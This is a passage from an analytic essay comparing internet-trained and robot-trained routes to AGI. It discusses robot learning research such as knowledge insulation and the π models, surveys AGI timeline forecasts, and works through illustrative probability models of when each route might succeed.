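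PaLM-E's first author, Danny Driess, later studied this damage at Physical Intelligence. The action expert's parameters start out random, so its early predictions are very wrong, and training sends large corrections back through the whole model. These corrections change the part that learned from the internet to suit an action expert that has not yet learned anything. In one trial, a robot trained this way was told to put a spoon in a bin and picked up a piece of trash instead.

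Driess and colleagues call their solution knowledge insulation. If h stands for the activations that the internet-trained part passes to the action expert, the expert receives sg(h) instead, where

sg(h) = h, but d sg(h)/dh = 0

The first equation means the action expert gets all the same information. The second means its mistakes don't change the part that produced h. That part still has to learn about robots, as the failure of the frozen version showed, so it trains separately to predict movements as tokens, as RT-2 does. It also keeps training on ordinary questions about pictures.

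With this change, the model followed instructions better and learned faster. The older method needed 7.5 times as many training steps to clear a table about as well. On a public set of tabletop tasks, the new model scored 0.55 and the older one 0.49, but each score has a margin of error of 0.09, so the difference could easily be due to chance. Mixing in web data without blocking the corrections also preserved much of the model's ability to follow instructions, so robot training doesn't have to destroy what a model learned from the internet.

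This is useful engineering, but it doesn't test the claim that the strong robot route depends on, which is that robot training will add to a model's internet knowledge. Driess and colleagues were trying to protect that knowledge from robot training, and they judged how much survived by whether robots picked up the right objects. The later tests of π0.5 and π0.7 also score what robots do. Such scores don't show whether a model has become better at, for example, explaining why a shelf collapsed.

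These results shouldn't count heavily against the strong robot route, either, because the models are small and their developers were trying to build good robots, not improve the models' writing. Kareer and colleagues found one hint in its favour: varied robot training gave a model a common representation of people and robots. Such a model might also reason better about what people in a video are doing, but the researchers measured the benefit only on robots.

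Developers could test the strong claim by making three copies of a leading internet model. The first would train further on robot recordings, including the commands sent to the motors. The second would train on the same videos without the commands, and the third on more text. All three would get equal computing time. They would then take a written test, without controlling a robot. The questions would cover kitchen plans, faulty machines and the likely results of unfamiliar actions, as well as topics unrelated to objects.

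If only the first copy improved, it would have learned something from the record of actions that video and text did not provide. If the first two improved equally, that would favour video instead. If the first copy became better at moving arms but at nothing else, physical skill would be a separate ability that developers could add whenever they needed it. A fourth copy that chose its own actions would be more expensive but would test the robot route more fairly, because the best argument for that route depends on the model running its own experiments rather than watching someone else's.

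### How practice changes reliability

A VLA that only imitates operators also copies their hesitations and mistakes. Reinforcement learning on real robots can correct some of these, because the robot also learns from its own attempts. Physical Intelligence tried this in 2025 with π*0.6. Robots made espresso, folded laundry and assembled boxes, and people stepped in when something went wrong. The company reported that this practice roughly halved the failure rate on some of the hardest tasks and more than doubled successes per hour.

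Halving the failures matters more in long jobs than in short ones. Suppose a chore has 20 steps and the robot has a 1 per cent chance of failing at each, independently of the others. It will finish the chore 82 per cent of the time (0.99^20). If practice halves the chance of failure at each step, that rises to 90 per cent. To finish 99 per cent of the time, the robot could fail at only about one step in 2,000, which would take more than four halvings. Each halving is likely to be harder than the last, because the robot has fewer failures to learn from.

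π*0.6 needed a separate specialist for each task, which would be a poor route to general intelligence if the specialists' skill stayed where it was. Ai and colleagues found that it did not have to. They added recordings of the specialists at work to π0.7's training data, and the single general model matched them at all three jobs. At folding varied laundry and building boxes, it completed more per hour than they did. A version of π0.7 that trained without any recordings of robots working by themselves was worse across these tasks, especially in speed.

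Those recordings included many failures, which the model would normally learn to imitate. To prevent this, the researchers labelled each recording with its length, a quality score from 1 to 5 and any mistakes. When the robot works, the software sets these labels to high speed, a quality of 5 and no mistakes. In a laundry test, a model with the labels kept improving as the researchers added slower and clumsier recordings, while extra data could make a model without them worse.

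This supports the robot builders' argument that a fleet can share what its members learn. It also shows that physical practice shares a weakness with digital practice, because people had to decide what counted as a mistake and how well each shirt was folded. Such judgments are easy enough for shirts and boxes, but much harder for comforting a patient or supervising a building site, where the people involved may disagree about whether the work went well.

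### What the robot route inherits

These VLAs all start from internet-trained models, as Karpathy's experience with web agents suggested they should. The robot route then depends partly on how far internet training can go. An earlier illustration gave the internet route a 60 per cent chance of ever producing AGI and the robot route an 80 per cent chance. Suppose the 80 per cent applies only if internet training first produces a good enough starting model, which has a 70 per cent chance of happening, and that the robot route otherwise has a 20 per cent chance. Its overall chance of success is then

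0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.62

The numbers are invented, but they show how quickly the advantage can shrink. The robot route is much more certain than the internet route only if robots can succeed where internet training has failed.

The models that robots start from are already good enough to be useful for household chores. π0.7 begins with a 4-billion-parameter model, which is tiny by current standards, and its failures have more to do with unfamiliar tasks than with not knowing what everyday objects are. AGI requires much more. A robot that managed a restaurant kitchen would have to judge which of two vague complaints mattered, change the plan when a delivery failed, and notice that the new cook was struggling. It would probably get that ability from a much larger internet-trained model, and with it the trouble such models have with unclear instructions and shifting goals. Working among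 cooks and customers might correct those faults, but only if what the robot learns there improves the model's judgement as well as its movements.

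## What each route implies for when AGI arrives

Forecasts of when AGI will arrive differ by decades, partly because forecasters disagree about how fast AI is improving and partly because they define AGI differently. A system that can do every desk job might arrive years before one that can also cook, or the two might arrive together.

### Forecasts with and without physical work

Metaculus, a website that scores people on the accuracy of their forecasts, runs two well-known questions on AGI, one about the first "weakly general" AI system and the other about the first "general" one. An older version of the weak question, *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, lists four tests for a single system, none of which involves a robot. The system must pass as human in a typed conversation, and work out what words like "it" refer to in at least 90 per cent of a set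 of tricky sentences. It must also do as well as three-quarters of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American university entrance exam, and explore all 24 rooms of the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play. It has to be able to explain its answers, so developers can't bundle four separate programs together.

The question about general AI is harder. According to Manifold's copy of it, *When will the first general AI system be devised*, judges can send the system text, images and audio for two hours while they try to make it fail. The system must also have general robotic ability, such as assembling a detailed model car from written instructions. It can learn to do this in any way, so an internet-trained model connected to robot arms could pass.

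In late October 2026, the median forecast on Metaculus was September 2027 for the weakly general system and November 2030 for the general one. Robotics probably explains part of the three-year gap, though the general system's other tests are harder too. The middle half of the forecast for the weak system began in September 2026, a month before the forecast was made. Some forecasters presumably think an existing system would qualify if someone ran all the tests and announced the result. The median for the weak system is also unstable, since in June it was June 2028.

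The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) used a test that leaves out physical work but is much harder in other ways. To pass, a commercially available system must outperform about 90 per cent of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 per cent of the useful non-physical tasks they do, and cost no more than five times as much as a person. The median expert saw an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the median forecast for when they will agree is 2050 among the experts and 2047 among superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of prediction.

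The experts' median date of 2050 assumes that AGI will eventually arrive, and they put the chance of that at 80 per cent. Their overall chance of AGI by 2050 is therefore only 40 per cent. On the same assumption, they give a 75 per cent chance of arrival by 2065, so their overall chance reaches 50 per cent in about 2057.

| Forecast | Physical work? | What counts | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, weakly general | No | Four tests on a computer | September 2027 |
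| Metaculus, general | Yes | Harder tests, including robotic assembly | November 2030 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | No | Beating most professionals in every desk occupation, at limited cost | 2050, if before 2100 |

The robot test is forecast to be passed twenty years earlier than the hardest test without a robot. A system can pass the robot test with one good demonstration, but it would fail the Institute's test if there were even one occupation it could not do, such as negotiating treaties. FutureSearch, which tracks how researchers' forecasts change, uses a milder definition, under which AI need only do most purely cognitive labour better, faster and more cheaply than people.

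The forecasters also differ. Metaculus users choose to take part and may be unusually enthusiastic about AI, while the Forecasting Research Institute's experts may be too cautious. The experts predicted that by the end of 2026 the best model would complete software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours, with an 80 per cent success rate. METR reported a figure of 3.1 hours while the Institute was still collecting answers. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reviewed forecasts from five kinds of expert and found that every group had moved its dates earlier in recent years, but that none was especially reliable.

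### What robot builders predict

People in robotics rarely give a date for AGI. They usually predict a "ChatGPT moment", when robots suddenly become useful for many everyday tasks. ChatGPT was not AGI, and four years later people still disagree about whether its successors are, so even if these predictions are right, physical AGI could come years after that moment.

| Forecaster | Date | What has to happen | Financial interest |
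|---|---|---|---|
| ACE Robotics | End of 2027, and 2031 to 2032 for broad use | A "ChatGPT moment", with no success rate given | Plans to sell shares to the public |
| Unitree | Perhaps 2027 or 2028 | About 80% of tasks in 80% of unfamiliar settings | Sells humanoids and has listed in Shanghai |
| AgiBot | 2029 to 2031 | Everyday tasks, 80–90% of the time | Sells humanoids and may list in Hong Kong |
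| Speakers at the World Robot Conference | 2029 to 2034 | Large-scale use, depending on the job | Many work for robot companies and suppliers |
| Sergey Levine | About 2030 | A robot that runs a household by itself | Co-founded Physical Intelligence |

Unitree's date has moved more than once. Its founder, Wang Xingxing, said in November 2025 that the moment might come in 2026 or 2027, and set the 80 per cent standard in the table. In August 2026 he said it was two to three years away at the earliest, according to Reuters. By October he thought it might take only one or two years, because OpenAI's next major model, GPT-7, could solve the problem outright. Wang runs a humanoid company, yet he thinks the breakthrough could come from a company on the internet route. TMTPost's *具身智能，卡在哪* criticises him for tying the date to a language model, which may be able to locate a cup but not tell how heavy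 or slippery it is.

Wang's standard is useful because other people can check it. A robot that did 80 per cent of tasks in 80 per cent of settings, and failed at everything else, would succeed 64 per cent of the time. TMTPost reports that Figure's robots completed 56 per cent of 420 attempts at chores in 30 unfamiliar homes. They made the bed in 67 per cent of attempts and folded towels in 62 per cent, but tidied the living room in only 40 per cent. The overall rate is not far below 64 per cent, but the test covered only three of the many chores in a home. Figure chose those chores and found the homes, and nobody outside the company has repeated the test.

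AgiBot's co-founder, Yao Maoqing, expects more data and larger models to bring the same gains to robots as they did to language models. *Humanoids will have their 'GPT-3.5' moment within 5 years* (Ang, 2026) reports that by a "GPT-3.5 moment" he means a system comparable to the one behind the original ChatGPT. When AgiBot increased its data from 300 hours to 30,000, its robot's average success rate on 100 simple tasks it had not practised rose from 17.1 to 44.1 per cent, or about 13.5 percentage points for each tenfold increase in data. If the trend continued, the robot would reach 80 per cent with roughly 14 million hours of data.

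ACE expects to collect tens of millions of hours of data within two years, so AgiBot's dates are not absurd. But two data points are not enough to establish a trend, and the robot's remaining failures may be harder to fix than the earlier ones.

ACE's chairman, Wang Xiaogang, distinguishes between a breakthrough in a robot's abilities and broad use, which he expects to take another four to five years. That distinction makes his forecast more believable than most. But his company has reason to want early attention, since Reuters reports that it hopes to sell shares "as early as permitted".

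At the World Robot Conference in Beijing in August, Zhang Jianzhong of the chip company Moore Threads said robot models were at least five years behind language models. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, so a constant five-year lag would put the equivalent for robots in November 2027, close to ACE's date. Zhang based his comparison partly on model size. According to Yicai Global's *Embodied AI Lags LLMs by at Least Five Years, Experts Say* (2026), most vision-language-action models have around 7 billion parameters, and a few dozen graphics processors can train them. Zhang, whose company makes graphics processors, thinks the next major breakthroughs will take thousands or even tens of thousands of them.

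Model size may be a poor guide to the lag, because a robot builder can also use a much larger general model such as GPT-6 Astra. At the same conference, Gordon Cheng of the Technical University of Munich suggested another way to shorten the lag. His team teaches robots the purpose of a task by having them watch people slice bread or sort oranges, which he says takes little data.

Forecasters who don't sell robots are optimistic about a narrower goal. On Metaculus' *Before 2030, will a commercially available, general-purpose robot capable of learning*, they gave a 74 per cent chance that, before 2030, someone will sell a general-purpose robot that can learn new tasks from video and costs under 20,000 dollars. A robot could meet that description and still be bad at most of the tasks it learned.

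Brooks, the most pessimistic forecaster here, expects even minimally dexterous humanoids to take more than ten years to become profitable. He also has a stake, since his company's wheeled robots compete with humanoids. He argues that technologies that reshaped the world economy, such as home electricity and shipping containers, needed over 50 years of continuous use at scale to do so. His argument is compatible with AGI arriving much earlier, because a machine can exist for decades before it changes how most people work.

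### Karpathy's ten years and the march of nines

In October 2025 Karpathy estimated that AGI was about a decade away, or around 2035. He told Patel that this was an intuition, based on some 15 years of watching AI predictions and how they turned out. He said companies still lacked an agent they could use like an employee or intern. Such an agent would have to remember what people told it and use a computer properly, neither of which requires a body.

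In *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*, Zvi Mowshowitz argues that a decade is too long an estimate for such an agent, though less unreasonable for full AGI. His main objection is that AI already speeds up AI research, so the ten years after 2025 should bring more progress than the ten before. METR's measurements since then support his view of the trend's direction, but they cover well-specified software tasks better than they cover an intern's job.

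Karpathy defines AGI as a system that can do any economically valuable task at least as well as a person. He calls leaving out physical work a "pretty major concession", because he guesses that only 10 to 20 per cent of the economy is purely knowledge work. Mowshowitz asked a language model, Claude Sonnet, and got an estimate that 30 to 35 per cent of jobs are purely knowledge work and 12 to 17 per cent are purely manual. Neither estimate is reliable, but if the second is roughly right, about half of all jobs mix the two, so a digital AGI could change most jobs while fully replacing only a minority.

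Karpathy came to distrust demonstrations because of self-driving cars. A Carnegie Mellon University truck drove itself in 1986, and around 2014 he took a ride in an early Waymo car that went perfectly. More than a decade after that ride, he told Patel that self-driving was still nowhere near finished, because there were few cars, they were not yet economical, and people in remote centres still helped them.

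He calls the work in between a "march of nines". A car reaches its first nine when it drives correctly 90 per cent of the time and its second at 99 per cent. Each further nine takes about as much work as the last. His team at Tesla achieved two or three nines in five years, or one every 1.7 to 2.5 years.

Suppose a home robot does 50 chores a day. At 90 per cent reliability it fails five times a day, and at 99 per cent once every two days. At 99.9 per cent it fails about every three weeks, and at 99.99 per cent less than twice a year. Going from 90 to 99.99 per cent means adding three nines, which takes between five and seven and a half years at Tesla's pace. If robots reached 90 per cent in 2029, the earliest year in AgiBot's range, they would reach 99.99 per cent between 2034 and 2037.

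Robots can reach that level much sooner on a fixed job. Ang reports that AgiBot's robots completed 99.99 per cent of over 64,000 manufacturing tasks in a six-day livestream, or about six failures. The company prepared by running eight-hour sessions at night for a month. But Figure's robots haven't reached 90 per cent reliability in unfamiliar homes. A robot that reaches 99.99 per cent on one production line may have to build up that reliability again on the next.

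There are good reasons to expect household robots to improve faster than self-driving cars did. Patel suggested to Karpathy that much of the decade went into teaching cars to recognize their surroundings, an ability that vision-language models now provide. Karpathy was not sure how much of it they provide. Many household mistakes also do little harm. The column in TMTPost distinguishes tasks like folding a quilt, where a poor result only looks bad, from tasks like tightening a screw to exactly 5 degrees, where 4 is loose and 6 strips the thread. A family might accept a robot that folds laundry correctly 99% of the time, but would want it to be far more reliable before letting it lift a baby.

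Digital work also needs many nines of reliability, because, as Karpathy pointed out, one mistake in professional software could leak the personal records of millions of people. But a program can run its tests thousands of times overnight, so each nine could take far less time than it does for cars. The comparison with cars is therefore stronger evidence that robots will be slow to arrive than that AGI on a computer is a decade away.

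### A simple model of the two routes

None of these forecasts directly compares the two routes, but a simple model shows what "slower but more certain" would mean in years. Let p be the probability that a route ever reaches AGI, and m the number of years it takes to reach half of that probability. Then

P(by year t) = p(1 − 2^(−t/m))

After m years the probability is half of p, after 2m years three-quarters of p, and so on. The table uses p = 0.6 and m = 5 for the internet route, and p = 0.95 and m = 20 for the robot route. These numbers are invented and describe someone who believes the claim about robots. The last column gives the chance that at least one route has succeeded, assuming the two succeed or fail independently.

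| Years from now | Internet route | Robot route | Either, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 30% | 15% | 41% |
| 10 | 45% | 28% | 60% |
| 20 | 56% | 48% | 77% |
| 30 | 59% | 61% | 84% |
| 50 | 60% | 78% | 91% |

The curves cross after about 28 years, so believing in the robot route would hardly change a government's plans for the next ten years, but it would affect which kind of research to fund for a generation.

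Changing one number at a time shows which of them matter most.

| Change | Internet route by year 10 | Robot route by year 10 | Curves cross after |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 28% | 28 years |
| Robots twice as fast (m = 10) | 45% | 48% | 8 years |
| Internet route half as fast (m = 10) | 30% | 28% | 16 years |
| Robots less certain (p = 0.7) | 45% | 21% | 56 years |
| Internet route more certain (p = 0.9) | 68% | 28% | 85 years |

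When the two curves cross depends heavily on p, the probability that each route eventually succeeds, which is also the hardest number to estimate. If p is 0.9 for the internet route, the robots' advantage takes most of a century to appear. If the robot route is both slower and less likely to succeed than the internet route, the curves never cross.

The model also shows why the claim about robots is hard to disprove. Suppose ten years pass and neither route has produced AGI. With the original numbers, and treating each route separately, the chance that the internet route will ever succeed falls from 60 per cent to 27 per cent, while the chance for robots falls only from 95 per cent to 93 per cent, because someone who believes in the robot route never expected much from it that early.

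The curve is unrealistic in at least one way, because each route's yearly chance of success is highest in the first year. That may be realistic for internet models, which already exist, but robots still lack enough data and good enough hands. If robots had no chance for the first five years and then followed the same curve, their probability of success by year 10 would be 15 per cent instead of 28.

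### When success on one route affects the other

The 60 per cent chance of AGI within ten years assumes that the routes are independent, but they share chips, investors and learning methods, and robot builders start from internet-trained models. The general formula subtracts the cases in which both succeed, to avoid counting them twice:

P(either) = P(internet) + P(robot) − P(both)

If robots succeeded by year 10 only in cases where the internet route had also succeeded, they would add nothing to the combined chance of AGI, which would be 45 per cent. If the two routes never both succeeded, the combined chance would be 73 per cent. The same two forecasts can therefore give any figure between 45 and 73 per cent, depending on how likely both routes are to succeed.

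In a more realistic case, AI research has an equal chance of a good or a bad decade. In a good decade, the internet route has a 70 per cent chance of reaching AGI and the robot route has a 45 per cent chance. In a bad decade, the chances are 20 and 11 per cent. The averages are still 45 and 28 per cent, but the chance that at least one route succeeds drops from 60 to 56 per cent.

That is a small change, but it has a larger effect on how well robots would serve as a backup for internet models. If the internet route fails in those ten years, conditions were probably bad for both routes, so the chance that robots succeeded in the same period is only 20 per cent, instead of 28.

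If language models stopped improving, investors and engineers might move to robotics and speed up its progress, which would push the total above 60 per cent. But a general loss of confidence in AI could just as easily leave both routes short of money.

### Digital AGI first, then robots

In the *AI 2027* scenario, which Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in 2025, AI systems automate AI research before they transform physical industry. The research organisation Forethought describes how an "industrial explosion" might follow, in which advanced AI speeds up robotics and robots then help build more robots. On this view, the internet route reaches AGI first and makes physical work achievable soon afterwards, so m for robots would shrink as soon as the internet route succeeded.

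Forecasts on Metaculus loosely fit this order. The median forecast for the gap between weakly general AI and the first superintelligent AI is 28 months. Adding that to the September 2027 date for weakly general AI gives January 2030, ten months before the median for the general system that has to assemble a model car. But different groups made the three forecasts, and the range for the gap is 8 months to almost ten years, so the sum is only suggestive.

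Even if robots suddenly became much more capable, they wouldn't be everywhere at once. Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, imagine that humanoids or wheeled robots with arms become able to do most manual tasks. Demand would be enormous, but manufacturers would still have to build factories and obtain components. Companies shipped humanoids at a rate of very roughly 50,000 a year in the first half of 2026. Production would have to double eleven times to reach 100 million a year. That would take eleven years if production doubled annually, or five and a half if it doubled every six months.

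People with desk jobs would therefore get the least warning. A company could release a capable system to millions of customers within weeks, and the clearest early signs might be inside its own research department, where few outsiders would see them. People with manual jobs would have years of warning while robot factories were built, but their work could change before the robots arrived, because a digital system could direct human workers through a headset or a phone. A government that measured progress by counting robots would notice these changes too late.

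### Both at about the same time

Eric Jang argued in 2024, when he led AI at the humanoid maker 1X, that digital and robotic AGI would arrive at roughly the same time, because once software agents have to deal with the real world, their developers face the problems that roboticists already have. Programmers of ordinary software can assume that a file will arrive intact, but roboticists can't assume that a light came on after the robot flipped the switch. A robot's motion sensor also gives similar readings whether the robot is going down in a lift or hanging from a hoist.

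An agent that orders a taxi or handles a complaint is in a similar position to a robot, because it can't know in advance how people will respond. Developers of both need systems that can store and search huge records of past events, detect when a model is uncertain, predict the results of an action before taking it, and improve from experience. If these are the same problems, a solution found on one route should soon help the other.

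Even where the two routes share a problem, they may not take the same time to solve it. A booking agent can try again seconds after a failure, while a robot that drops a glass has to wait for someone to sweep the floor. Jang also wrote that the hardware was ready, but Tesla's later difficulties with robot hands make that hard to believe. The gap between the two routes has probably widened since 2024, although Astra can control some simulated robots without special training, which is the kind of convergence Jang predicted. Wang's hopes for GPT-7 depend on further convergence.

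If Jang is right, machines would become able to do office and manual jobs within the same few years, so people who lost desk jobs couldn't count on moving into trades that AI had not yet reached. He expects the change in robotics to seem sudden, as it did with ChatGPT, so everyone could have little warning. Software would still spread faster than robots, because going from the first thousand capable robots to a million would require several factories. Manual workers would have a few years between seeing that a robot could do their work and having one at their own workplace.

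### Robots after a digital stall

In the remaining order, internet-trained models stop improving short of AGI, and robots supply what is missing. Researchers who call the lack of physical interaction a bottleneck, as Lu Cewu and Wang He do in China, should expect something like this. It is the only one of the three orders in which the robot route reaches AGI because of what robots learn, rather than because a digital system has already solved most of the problem.

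The robot route would give society the longest warning. Models would keep failing at the same kinds of work for years, and developers would need large fleets of robots where people could see them. Researchers could measure whether each year of robot experience improved the models' judgement. If the change took 20 years, the value of m in the model, schools and governments would have time to respond.

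But people could easily waste that time. After a long stall, many would conclude that AGI was never coming and stop preparing for it. The final step could also be quick, because what the robots learned would be stored in a model, which is software. After two decades of slow, visible practice in kitchens and warehouses, companies could copy the resulting upgrade to every office computer in a week.
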